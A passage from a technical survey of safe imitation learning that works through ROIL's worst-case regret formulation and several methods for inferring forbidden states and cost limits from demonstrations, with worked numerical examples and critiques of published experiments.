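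Doko and colleagues designed the method for records that contain states in the wrong proportions. A trainer might record fifty passes near a staircase and only one in the corridor, because the staircase is harder. The record might consist of disconnected state-action pairs instead of complete runs, or the robot might start somewhere else once deployed. In each case the record still shows the right action in the states it contains, but it gives a poor estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, so methods that match those expectations try to match the wrong values.

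### Policies consistent with the demonstrations

Let $D$ be the set of recorded state-action pairs. The policies consistent with it are

$$\Pi(D) = \{\pi : \pi(a\mid s) = 1 \ \text{ for every } (s,a)\in D\}$$

A state restricts the policy in the same way whether it appears in the demonstrations once or a thousand times. A deterministic demonstrator's policy always belongs to $\Pi(D)$. In a state without demonstrations, $\Pi(D)$ allows every action, including the most dangerous one.

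A policy is consistent with the demonstrations if its occupancies satisfy $x(s,a) = 0$ whenever $D$ contains $s$ with an action other than $a$. These equations are linear, so the occupancies of the consistent policies still form a polytope. Doko and colleagues assume that every state has some chance of being the starting state. Without that assumption, the occupancies would not determine an action in states the policy never reaches, which matters if someone puts the robot down in one of them.

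### Minimising the worst-case regret

ROIL assumes that the true reward is $w\cdot\phi$, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 (written $\|w\|_1 \le 1$). In the basic version the demonstrations don't narrow this set of rewards, so the demonstrator need not be close to optimal. The method solves

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi(D)}\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi(D)}\ \max_{\|w\|_1\le 1}\ w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi')-\mu(\pi)\big)$$

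Here $\pi'$ is a guess at the demonstrator's policy, so regret is measured against what the demonstrator might have done, not against the best policy for each reward.

The two maximisations look difficult, because the weights multiply the feature totals of $\pi'$ and both are unknown. However, if the absolute weights can sum to at most 1, the worst choice puts all the weight on the single feature with the largest gap. For a given $\pi'$ the regret is then

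$$\max_i\ \big|\mu_i(\pi') - \mu_i(\pi)\big|$$

For each feature $i$, let $h_i$ be the highest total that any consistent policy achieves and $l_i$ the lowest. The worst $\pi'$ achieves one of these extremes, so the worst-case regret of $\pi$ is the largest of the differences $h_i - \mu_i(\pi)$ and $\mu_i(\pi) - l_i$. Minimising it is a linear program:

$$\min_{x\ge 0,\;t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i - \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\phi_i(s,a) \le t, \quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\phi_i(s,a) - l_i \le t \ \text{ for every } i$$

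The occupancies must also satisfy the flow and consistency equations. To find $h_i$, the designer deletes the alternatives to each demonstrated action and solves the MDP with feature $i$ as the reward. Solving it again with the reward's sign reversed gives $l_i$. With 25 features, this takes 50 ordinary planning problems and one linear program.

The limit on the weights is partly a matter of convenience. If each of the 25 weights could independently take any value from −1 to 1, the set would have more than 33 million corners to check instead of 50. Doko and colleagues note that several other popular choices make the problem NP-hard. Lazzati and Metelli object that, in worst-case methods generally, it is unclear what bias a particular bounded set of rewards introduces. ROIL's result also depends on the scale of the features, because a feature measured in small units produces small gaps.

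Let $t^*$ be the smallest achievable $t$. Under any reward in the set, the robot earns at most $t^*$ less than the demonstrator. This holds regardless of the proportions in the record, as long as the demonstrator is deterministic and the dynamics are correct. If the robot has a new starting point, the designer puts the new starting distribution into the flow equations and solves the program again with the same demonstrations.

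### The centre of the plausible set

The linear program has a geometric interpretation in which each consistent policy is a point whose coordinates are its feature totals. These points fill a convex shape that contains the demonstrator's point. ROIL looks for a point whose greatest distance from any other point in the shape is as small as possible, where distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. Such a point is called a Chebyshev centre. With two features, it is the centre of a smallest square that encloses the shape.

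Doko and colleagues' formula for the centre allows any policy, consistent or not, so its result doesn't always solve the original problem, although they claim it does. Suppose there are three features, and the consistent policies are all mixes of three policies with totals (0, 2, 2), (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The point (1, 1, 1) is within 1 of all of them, but no mix reaches it, because the coordinates of a mix add up to 4. The best mix is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), with a greatest distance of 4/3. If some inconsistent policy achieves (1, 1, 1), the formula selects that policy, and the robot departs from a demonstrated action. The linear program above avoids this problem because it considers only consistent policies.

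Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out a similar effect when a learner outputs a reward. The choice that minimises worst-case loss is the centre of the set of rewards that fit the evidence, and it may lie outside that set. They also propose using this minimum loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a given task. In ROIL, it is $t^*$. If it is too large, the designer should collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

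### A record in the wrong proportions

Doko and colleagues use a two-state example to show how matching can fail even when the record contains every state. A vehicle is either on the road or on the verge, and it can't leave the verge. On the road, *straight* keeps it there with probability 0.99 and otherwise puts it on the verge, while *swerve* always puts it on the verge. The vehicle starts on the road with probability 0.9, and the discount is 0.9. The demonstrator always drives straight.

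Let $x$ be the occupancy of (road, straight) and $y$ that of (road, swerve). The flow equation for the road is

$$x + y = 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.99\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = 0.9 - 0.109\,x$$

The demonstrator never swerves, so $y = 0$ and $x = 0.9/0.109 = 8.26$. The total is 10, which leaves 1.74 for the verge. (The formula that Doko and colleagues print gives −90 and 100 for this discount and slip probability, which no policy can achieve. Their conclusion survives the correction.)

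Now suppose the record has one demonstration for each state. The two demonstrated state-action pairs are equally frequent, so the estimated occupancies are 5 and 5. The linear-programming form of apprenticeship learning, without its assumption about the signs of the weights, picks the policy that minimizes the largest gap from this estimate. With one feature per state-action pair, that policy has $x = 5$. A higher $x$ would widen the gap for the verge, and a lower $x$ would widen the gap for swerving.

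| | Road, straight | Road, swerve | Verge | Largest gap from estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the record | 5 | 0 | 5 | |
| Demonstrator | 8.26 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.26 |
| Closest match | 5 | 0.355 | 4.645 | 0.355 |

The closest match swerves with probability 0.355/5.355, or about 6.6%, at each step on the road. A vehicle that starts on the road has an 88% chance of eventually swerving, although the demonstrator drove straight there in the record. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not help, because the estimate would still be 5 and 5.

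Adversarial imitation has the same weakness. Its original form measures the mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is almost five times larger for the demonstrator's own policy than for the policy that swerves.

ROIL recovers the demonstrator's policy here because the record contains both states, so only one policy is consistent with it. Plain behaviour cloning would recover the same policy, so ROIL differs from cloning only when some states are missing from the record.

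### One missing state

In the second example, a robot starts at a fork. Turning left takes it to a charging bay, where it stays and earns 1 per step. Turning right takes it to a stairwell, where it stays and loses 1 per step. The demonstrator turns left and earns $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. The record contains many demonstrations, all from the bay.

Suppose the only feature is the true reward, 1 in the bay and −1 in the stairwell. The robot doesn't know whether its weight is positive or negative. The consistent policies can turn either way, so the highest total is 9 and the lowest is −9. If the robot turns left with probability $p$, its total is $18p - 9$, and the program becomes

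$$\min\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad 9 - (18p-9) \le t, \qquad (18p-9) + 9 \le t$$

The solution is $p = 1/2$ and $t = 9$. The robot ends up in the stairwell half the time. Its expected return is 0 instead of 9, so its actual regret equals the worst case.

Always turning left would have a worst-case regret of 18, because the demonstrator might have turned right under the opposite reward. The hedge halves this worst-case regret but gains nothing on average over the possibilities. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) builds a family of tasks from many copies of a similar fork, where one action avoids a bad state and the other leads to it. If a copy is missing from the demonstrations, the learner has a one-half chance of reaching its bad state, averaged over the two possible layouts, whatever probability the learner assigns to each action.

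For safety, the more serious problem is that ROIL treats every action in an undemonstrated state as one the demonstrator might have taken. The set $\Pi(D)$ includes a policy that heads for the stairwell, and the hedge moves halfway towards that policy. Knowledge about the hazard solves this problem. The robot always turns left if the designer knows that the weight is non-negative, as Syed and Schapire's method assumes, or adds a constraint that sets the occupancy of the stairwell to zero.

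### Using the proportions when they are reliable

The record contains one clue that basic ROIL ignores. If it is a fair sample of the demonstrator's time, then many demonstrations in the bay and none in the stairwell suggest that the demonstrator turned left. Doko and colleagues let the designer use this clue by keeping only consistent policies whose feature totals are close to the estimate $\hat\mu_E$:

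$$\Pi_\varepsilon(D) = \{\pi\in\Pi(D) : \max_i |\mu_i(\pi) - \hat\mu_{E,i}| \le \varepsilon\}$$

In the fork example, the estimate puts all 10 units of occupancy in the bay, so $\hat\mu_E = 10$. Always turning left gives a total of 9, the closest any policy can get. With $\varepsilon = 1$, only that policy is allowed and the regret falls to 0. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the allowed totals run from 8 to 9. The centre of that range is 8.5, so the robot turns left 97% of the time and has a regret of 0.5.

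The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. The robot's total for a feature differs from the estimate by at most $\varepsilon$, and the estimate differs from the demonstrator's total by the sampling error. Under every reward in the set,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_i\big|\mu_{E,i} - \hat\mu_{E,i}\big| + \varepsilon$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to the sampling error makes the bound twice that error. The designer doesn't know the error, so Doko and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to a constant $\eta \ge 1$ times the smallest gap any policy can achieve. They note that the bound essentially matches the one for linear-programming apprenticeship. Unlike that method, this version of ROIL never departs from a demonstrated action.

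If the record is not a fair sample, the sampling error stays large however many demonstrations there are. The program can sometimes reveal this. In the road example, some policy comes within 0.355 of the estimate, but the only consistent policy is 3.26 away. If $\eta$ is below 9.2, $\Pi_\varepsilon(D)$ is empty and the program has no solution. A designer who finds no solution should stop relying on the proportions.

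A second refinement, reward pruning, assumes the demonstrator is nearly optimal. It narrows the set of rewards with the inequalities from the previous section, but uses the estimate $\hat\mu_E$ in place of the demonstrator's true totals and allows a shortfall of up to $\tau$. At the fork with $\tau = 0$, pruning excludes every negative weight, and the robot turns left. In practice, Doko and colleagues draw random weights and choose $\tau$ so that 10% of them satisfy the inequalities.

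Pruning brings back the dependence on proportions that ROIL was supposed to remove. Doko and colleagues emphasise that whether a policy is optimal doesn't depend on where it starts, but the pruning test compares estimated returns, which do depend on which states appear in the record. Suppose the vehicle in the road example earns 1 for each step it drives straight on the road. The demonstrator is then optimal with a return of 8.26, but its estimated return is only 5. Any $\tau$ below 3.26 would discard the true reward. This would do no harm in the example, because every action is already fixed, but with missing states the robot would lose its guarantee. Keeping a fixed 10% of the random weights doesn't ensure that the true reward, or one close to it, is among those kept.

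Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, had already combined fixed actions with matching elsewhere. Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, applies to tasks of $T$ steps with known dynamics and a deterministic demonstrator, and it needs complete runs:

1. Split the $n$ recorded runs into two halves at random.
2. Fix the demonstrated action in every state that appears in the first half (a policy here may have a different rule for each step).
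3. From the second half, estimate how often the demonstrator reaches each state-action pair *after* having visited a state missing from the first half.
4. Among the policies that satisfy step 2, pick the one whose own frequencies for such visits are closest to these estimates.

The learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator in the first half's states, so the algorithm does not need to match anything in a run that stays within them. Only the remaining runs can cause a loss, and they become rarer as $n$ grows. With $|S|$ states, the expected loss is at most $|S|\,T^{3/2}/n$ up to a constant factor, compared with $|S|\,T^2/n$ for cloning in the same setting. For a task of 100 steps, this reduces the bound by a factor of ten. Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured that ordinary matching can't achieve this rate because it may choose a different action even in states where the record shows the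 demonstrator's action, as happens on the road.

A later paper by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proves that no algorithm can avoid the $T^{3/2}$ growth in the worst case once there are three states. But if the demonstrator is known to be optimal, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for three-state tasks with rewards only at the final step, and its loss is of order $1/n$ regardless of $T$.

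### Tests on a grid

In 2024, Doko and colleagues tested ROIL on a 40-by-40 grid. Each cell has a colour, each colour is a feature, and the reward is a sum of these features with random weights. The robot can move up, down, left or right, but each move has a small chance of taking it to a different neighbouring cell. The demonstrator follows the optimal policy for the true reward.

The experiments used up to 10,000 state-action pairs, collected in two ways. Either the states came from the demonstrator's own runs, or a policy that chose actions at random visited the states and the demonstrator supplied the right action for each. The experiments compared ROIL, with and without reward pruning, against three other methods: linear-programming apprenticeship, the original form of adversarial imitation, and a simple form of cloning that acts at random in states without demonstrations. The results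 are averages over ten random seeds.

Linear-programming apprenticeship did very well with the demonstrator's states, but both it and the other matching method did poorly with states from the random policy, because more samples did not necessarily improve their estimates. ROIL did well in both settings, although it was quite conservative when the record was small. Pruning made it less conservative and improved its performance significantly.

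The results confirm that matching fails when the proportions are wrong, but they are weaker evidence for the hedge. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so 10,000 samples drawn uniformly at random would miss only about three of them, and almost any method that copies the demonstrated actions would do well. The hedge matters most when the record is small, which is where ROIL was conservative. One of the two performance measures, worst-case regret, favours ROIL because ROIL minimises it. The demonstrator really was optimal, which also helped pruning.

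The second way of collecting data would be hard to use near a real hazard. A robot moving at random would sometimes reach the top of the staircase, and someone would have to say what to do there. In a simulator the method is safe, and it provides demonstrations near danger, which a careful demonstrator's own runs lack.

### Conditions for using the method

The basic method depends on the demonstrator being deterministic. Suppose the demonstrator slows down in 90% of visits to a junction and stops in the other 10%. There is a 35% chance that ten recorded visits show only slowing down, in which case $\Pi(D)$ excludes the demonstrator's policy. If the visits show both actions, no policy is consistent with them. A single recorded mistake is also dangerous, because it becomes the required action in that state.

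Doko and colleagues suggest allowing each action's probability to differ from its recorded frequency $\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)$ by up to some $\delta$. Multiplying by the total occupancy of the state keeps the condition linear:

$$\Big|x(s,a) - \hat\pi_E(a\mid s)\sum_{a'}x(s,a')\Big| \;\le\; \delta\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$$

A tolerance of $\delta$ permits some randomness, but it also allows the robot to take an undemonstrated action with probability up to $\delta$ in every recorded state. A designer who wants to rule out an action completely must do so separately.

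The linear program has one variable for each state-action pair, or 6,400 for the grid. It also treats states as unrelated, so a demonstration in one cell doesn't restrict the action in the next. In a continuous state space, a robot would almost never return to exactly the same state, so nearly every state would count as undemonstrated and $\Pi(D)$ would restrict almost nothing. Doko and colleagues leave continuous states and neural networks to future work, and Doko's website lists no follow-up paper to ROIL.

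The method also needs the correct dynamics for deployment. The dynamics model doesn't affect the fixed actions, but it determines the hedge and the value of $t^*$, so an error in it can invalidate the regret bound. A correct model of a wet floor would restore the bound, but the robot would still have to copy what the demonstrator did on a dry floor, even where that had become dangerous. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and drops the assumption that the dynamics stay the same between training and deployment.

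## Inferring forbidden states and cost limits from demonstrations

At the fork, ROIL sent the robot into the stairwell half the time because the designer had not specified that the stairwell was dangerous. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer such dangers from the demonstrations, but it usually needs a known reward, which ROIL does not. If the demonstrator avoids a route that would have earned more under that reward, the route is probably forbidden, as the landing seemed to be for the first delivery robot.

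Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers can often specify a task's goal but not everything the agent should avoid. In their example, two bridges lead to a goal, and there is a lion on the shorter one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there on the reward alone learns to take the shorter bridge. A recording of someone taking the longer bridge shows that the shorter one is best avoided, but not why.

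If a demonstrator passes up a gain out of habit or ignorance, like the shopkeeper who overestimated storage costs, the learner can infer a prohibition that doesn't exist.

### The most likely forbidden set

An earlier method could list the places that better-paying runs pass through and the demonstrations avoid, but it had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by probability. They assume that the demonstrator chooses a run $\xi$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward $R(\xi)$:

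$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $C$ is a set of forbidden state-action pairs, $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all runs that avoid $C$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The formula is for deterministic dynamics.

Enlarging $C$ removes terms from $Z(C)$ but leaves the numerator for each recorded run unchanged, provided the run still avoids $C$. Let $P_0(C)$ be the probability that an unrestricted demonstrator would choose a run that enters $C$. Forbidding $C$ then divides the likelihood of each recorded run by $1 - P_0(C)$. The likelihood is therefore highest for the set with the largest $P_0(C)$ among those that no recorded run enters.

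Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with weights $e^{\beta R}$ of 6, 3 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the second. With no restrictions, the probability of that choice is 3/10. Forbidding the first route raises it to 3/4, and forbidding the third as well raises it to 1.

| Forbidden routes | Likelihood of one recording | Likelihood of ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.000006 |
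| First | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| First and third | 1 | 1 |

The demonstrator had a good reason to skip the third route, which has the lowest reward. Forbidding that route still raises the likelihood, because the model otherwise gives the demonstrator a one-in-four probability of taking it on each run once the first route is closed. More recordings make this problem worse. Forbidding the third route multiplies the likelihood by 4/3 after one recording and by about 18 after ten.

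This reasoning would be sound if the demonstrator really chose so randomly. But a careful person who always takes the best permitted route would never take the third, so its absence from the record would not be evidence that it is forbidden. A higher $\beta$ represents a more careful demonstrator. Doubling $\beta$ squares the weights to 36, 9 and 1, and the likelihood of one recording with only the first route forbidden rises to 0.9, so forbidding the third route as well increases the likelihood by less.

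Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with nothing forbidden and repeatedly adds the restriction that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. A restriction can cover a state, an action or a feature, such as speeds above 100 km/h. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trade-off between the probability ruled out and the size of the forbidden set, which keeps the search from forbidding everything unvisited. The first route accounts for 0.6 of the probability and the third for 0.1, so if each forbidden route adds a penalty between 0.1 and 0.6, the search forbids the first route and then stops.

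The penalty does not separate a harmless, low-reward route from a dangerous one. If the third route is a staircase, the same penalty still allows the robot to use it, and the robot will do so as soon as a new errand makes the route rewarding enough.

Because every recorded run must avoid $C$, a single recorded crossing of the landing rules out every set that forbids it.

### A probability for each restriction

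Bayesian constraint inference gives every candidate set a probability. The designer starts with a prior probability for each set, multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that set, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the first and third routes each have a 10% prior chance of being off limits, independently, and the second is known to be open. After one demonstration of the second route, the probabilities are 22% for the first route and 11% for the third. After ten, the first route's probability is more than 99.9% and the third's is 66%.

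The designer can then decide how much certainty a prohibition needs. A 66% chance might justify a short detour if the danger is a staircase, but not if it is a scratched floor. The probabilities still depend on how random the demonstrator is assumed to be, and that assumption raised the third route from 10% to 66%. Exact calculation is infeasible for large problems. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes VICRL, a widely used method that approximates the distribution with variational inference. It also describes methods that let the designer state a confidence level and then look for a constraint that is, with that probability, at least as strict as the true one.

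### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

Scobee and Sastry's search tests candidates one at a time and needs the dynamics, so it can't handle a robot with continuous states. Anwar and colleagues replace the set $C$ with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output between 0 and 1 indicates how likely it is that the action is allowed. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward while keeping the expected total of $1-\zeta$ below a small limit.
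2. Run this policy, then raise $\zeta$ on the demonstrations and lower it on the policy's runs.

The second step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is a difference of two averages over $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $M$ runs $\hat\tau_j$ of the policy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla \log\zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla\log\zeta(\hat\tau_j)$$

Here $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of $\zeta$ over the steps of a run. The two terms cancel in states that the policy and the demonstrator visit equally often, and $\zeta$ falls in states that only the policy visits.

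The initial policy chooses the three routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each route has its own value of $\log\zeta$, the gradient is −0.6 for the first, +0.7 for the second and −0.1 for the third. Permission for the first route falls six times as fast as for the third, but both keep falling. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for values of $\zeta$ below 1, which serves the same purpose as the penalty on the size of the set.

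Their theory concerns strict prohibitions, with a limit of zero in the first step. In practice the network never outputs exactly 1, so no policy could meet that limit, and they use a small positive one instead. The learned policy therefore satisfies its constraint only on average, even though the constraint represents places the agent should never enter. The agent also learns by trial and error, and in the early rounds it heads straight for whatever the demonstrator avoided. This is harmless in a simulator, but it rules out training in the real environment.

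### Demonstrations of several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, drop the assumption that the demonstrator chooses runs in proportion to the exponential of their reward. They look for the policy with the highest reward among those that are at least as safe as the demonstrator under every candidate cost $c$ in some class. This amounts to a game:

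$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_\pi\ \big[\,J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\,\big]$$

The policy maximises the reward minus a penalty $\lambda c$, and its opponent chooses the cost $c$ that most favours the demonstrator over the policy. In practice, the algorithm solves a constrained MDP in each round, with the demonstrator's total cost as the limit, and then updates $c$ using all the policies so far.

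They prove that one of the costs found along the way leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J_{c^*}(\pi) - J_{c^*}(\pi_E) \le \bar\varepsilon\, T \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_r(\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_E)$$

where $c^*$ is the true cost and $T$ is the number of steps. The quantity $\bar\varepsilon$ measures how far the opponent's choices fell short of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and it shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The demonstrator need not be optimal, but the true cost must belong to the class. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the costs has this property, so the algorithm picks one with validation data.

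The game can forbid too many states, for the same reason as the likelihood. Many training methods reward a policy for acting randomly, which gives it some chance of visiting every reachable state. The opponent then gains by putting a cost on every state the demonstrator didn't visit. These costs do little harm to a policy for the same task, but they may block a policy for a new task.

Demonstrations of other tasks under the same restrictions reduce the problem. Suppose the three routes have weights of 6, 1 and 3 for a second errand, and its demonstrator takes the third route.

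| Forbidden routes | First errand | Second errand | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| First and third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The most likely explanation is now that only the first route is forbidden, without any penalty on the size of the forbidden set. The second errand also strengthens the evidence against the first route, because two people with different aims chose not to take it.

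In the multi-task version of the game, the opponent must choose a single cost for all the tasks from those that permit every demonstration, while the weight $\lambda$ can differ from task to task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues give a condition for identifying the true cost exactly, which requires as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, each incurring as much cost as the limit allows. On the 40-by-40 grid from the previous section, that would be 6,400 policies. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim instead for a policy that is safe and performs well.

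A recent experiment suggests that, even on a small grid, two kinds of demonstrator can be too few to distinguish forbidden cells from cells the demonstrators just didn't visit. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) recorded ten runs each from a simulated demonstrator who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks, on a 6-by-6 grid with water that neither could enter. Their method sorted the 20 unlabelled runs into groups, estimated each group's preferences, and added forbidden cells one at a time until another cell no longer raised the log-likelihood by more than a threshold. It found the water but also forbade several ordinary cells that neither demonstrator had visited. The demonstrators chose their runs the way the method assumes, so a wrong model of the demonstrator does not explain the error.

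The threshold is also hard to set. Forbidding the third route on the first errand raises the total log-likelihood by 0.29 with one recording and by 0.58 with two. If the threshold applies to the total, as in Shah and colleagues' formula, a threshold of 0.5 allows the route after the first recording and forbids it after the second.

### Mixtures of safe policies

All the methods so far need to be given the reward, except Shah and colleagues', which estimates it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a designer who has several safe demonstrators does not need to know or estimate their rewards. Suppose $k$ demonstrators, with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, each keep every cost $c_j$ within its limit $d_j$. The designer knows that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, $c_j = u_j\cdot\phi$, but does not know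 the weights $u_j$ or the limits $d_j$.

The expected total cost of a policy is then $u_j\cdot\mu(\pi)$, which is linear in its feature expectations. Take any shares $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and any policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are the corresponding mix of the demonstrators'. Its cost is

$$u_j\cdot\mu(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\; u_j\cdot\mu(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\, d_j \;=\; d_j$$

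This holds for every $j$, whatever the weights $u_j$ are. A policy is therefore safe if its feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations, the smallest shape without dents that contains all those points. Each flat face of the hull gives a linear inequality, so the designer can use these inequalities as the limits of a constrained MDP and solve it for any new reward. The demonstrators can be far from optimal, as long as they are safe.

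Suppose that in the corridor, the true limit on time on the landing is 2. One demonstrator always takes the detour and has a total of 0. Another has a different errand and a total of 1.2. The hull then contains every policy with a total between 0 and 1.2. On an errand that gives a reward of 1 for each step on the landing, the robot earns 1.2, although it could safely earn 2.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that the method only recombines earlier behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that such caution is unavoidable without further assumptions, because the demonstrations are equally consistent with a true limit of 1.2. They also prove that the loss disappears as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal for varied rewards drawn from the same distribution as the new tasks. However, the demonstrations may have to reveal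 many corners of the true safe set, typically on the order of $n^{d/2}$ for $n$ constraints and $d$ features, or about 100,000 for ten of each.

The guarantee limits only the average cost across runs, which *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) calls a "soft" limit. Suppose the limit is 2 and a demonstrator has a cost of 10 in one run out of five and no cost in the others. The average is 2, so this demonstrator counts as safe. If the robot imitates this demonstrator in half its runs and one who never incurs a cost in the other half, its average cost is 1, but one run in ten still has a cost of 10.

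Single runs are safe from a cost if it is never negative and every demonstrator's total for it is exactly zero. Every mixture then also has a total of zero, so the robot incurs that cost with probability zero. As on the raised platform, this guarantee requires features that express the cost. If distance is the only feature, the hull can include a robot that keeps touching the edge, even if no demonstrator ever did.

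Estimating feature expectations from recorded runs adds another error. Lindner and colleagues bound the chance that a policy in the estimated hull exceeds a limit by more than $\varepsilon$. The number of runs they need from each demonstrator is proportional to the number of features and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. A smaller hull that allows for the estimation error can restore exact safety, but it takes longer to compute and may exclude too many safe policies.

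### Whether an ordinary penalty would do

Hugessen and colleagues argued in 2024 that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does as well as methods designed for constraints. This is plausible because the weight $\lambda$ and the cost $c$ appear in the game only as the product $\lambda c$. If the class of costs contains every positive multiple of its members, choosing the two separately is the same as choosing a single penalty. The game then becomes inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known, a simplification that loses nothing when there is only one task.

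Lindner and colleagues give two reasons why penalties can't always replace limits, and the corridor illustrates both. With a limit of 2 on the landing, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 5/18. Any reward that makes this policy optimal without a limit must make the two actions equally good, since otherwise the robot would do better by always choosing the better one. Always taking the shortcut is then optimal too, even though its total of 4.74 exceeds the limit, so every reward that explains the demonstrations also permits an unsafe policy.

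The second reason is that a single penalty may not explain demonstrations from several tasks. Under the original rewards, always taking the shortcut earns 5.26 more than always taking the detour. Always taking the shortcut means spending 4.74 steps on the landing, so the two actions are equally good only if each step there has a penalty of 1.11. On the errand that gives a reward of 1 for each step on the landing, the penalty must be exactly 1. The limit and the demonstrated behaviour are the same in both tasks, but the required penalties differ. Kim, Swamy and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their weight $\lambda$ can differ between tasks.

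Neither argument applies if the landing is completely off limits, because any penalty above 1.11 then makes the detour the best choice in both tasks. But the demonstrations show only that the penalty is at least 1.11. If the learner infers a penalty of 2, an errand's reward of 5 for each step on the landing will outweigh it, whereas a prohibition would rule out the landing whatever the reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is therefore reasonable for forbidden states in the demonstrated task, but riskier for cost limits or for tasks with larger rewards.

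Papadopoulos and Vouros tested their own method, SafeQIL, against two constraint learners and a pure imitator trained by adversarial imitation. SafeQIL estimates the return of each action instead of inferring a constraint. It counts the task reward only to the extent that a second network, $D(s)$, classifies the state as one the demonstrator visits. In unfamiliar states it applies a penalty of $\log D(s)$, which is −0.7 at $D(s) = 0.5$ and −4.6 at $D(s) = 0.01$. It also discourages higher return estimates in an unfamiliar state than in a similar demonstrated one.

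They judge states one by one because earlier methods multiply the probabilities across a whole run. A run of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe then scores only 0.37, so a few doubtful steps can get an entire run classed as unsafe, and after that the agent has no incentive to return to safety.

The experiment used four simulated tasks. For each task, a person gave 40 demonstrations by keyboard and never incurred a safety cost. Each entry lists the average reward and then the average cost over 40 test runs, repeated with three random seeds.

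| Task | Person | SafeQIL | VICRL | Pure imitation | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 |

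Constraint learning was clearly better than imitation only on the circling task, where VICRL had more than twice the reward and about a sixth of the cost. On the first task, VICRL had a higher cost than an agent with no constraint. On the last two, it was safer than imitation but failed at the tasks. Anwar and colleagues' method had no consistent advantage over imitation either. These results partly support the sceptics, although the pure imitator ignored the known reward, so it is not quite the method they have in mind.

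SafeQIL had a lower average cost than imitation on all four tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe it as the only method that reduced the cost on the first task while keeping a positive reward, but their table shows that imitation did both. With three seeds, some differences are also well within the noise. For example, SafeQIL's cost on the button task was 70 with a standard deviation of 73. Removing the cap on estimates in unfamiliar states reduced the average cost on the first task from 34 to 29, so the argument for the cap is that results varied less between seeds with it. Every learned policy was much less safe than the person it learned from.

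### Taking a constraint to a new task

A learned constraint is most useful if it holds for tasks nobody demonstrated. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) tested whether their constraints do so in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Their method encloses the demonstrated feature values in boxes and treats everything outside as forbidden. It then drops any rule that an agent rarely breaks during training, on the assumption that a region the agent has no reason to enter is probably not a true restriction. The remaining rules form a short logical formula that a person can read.

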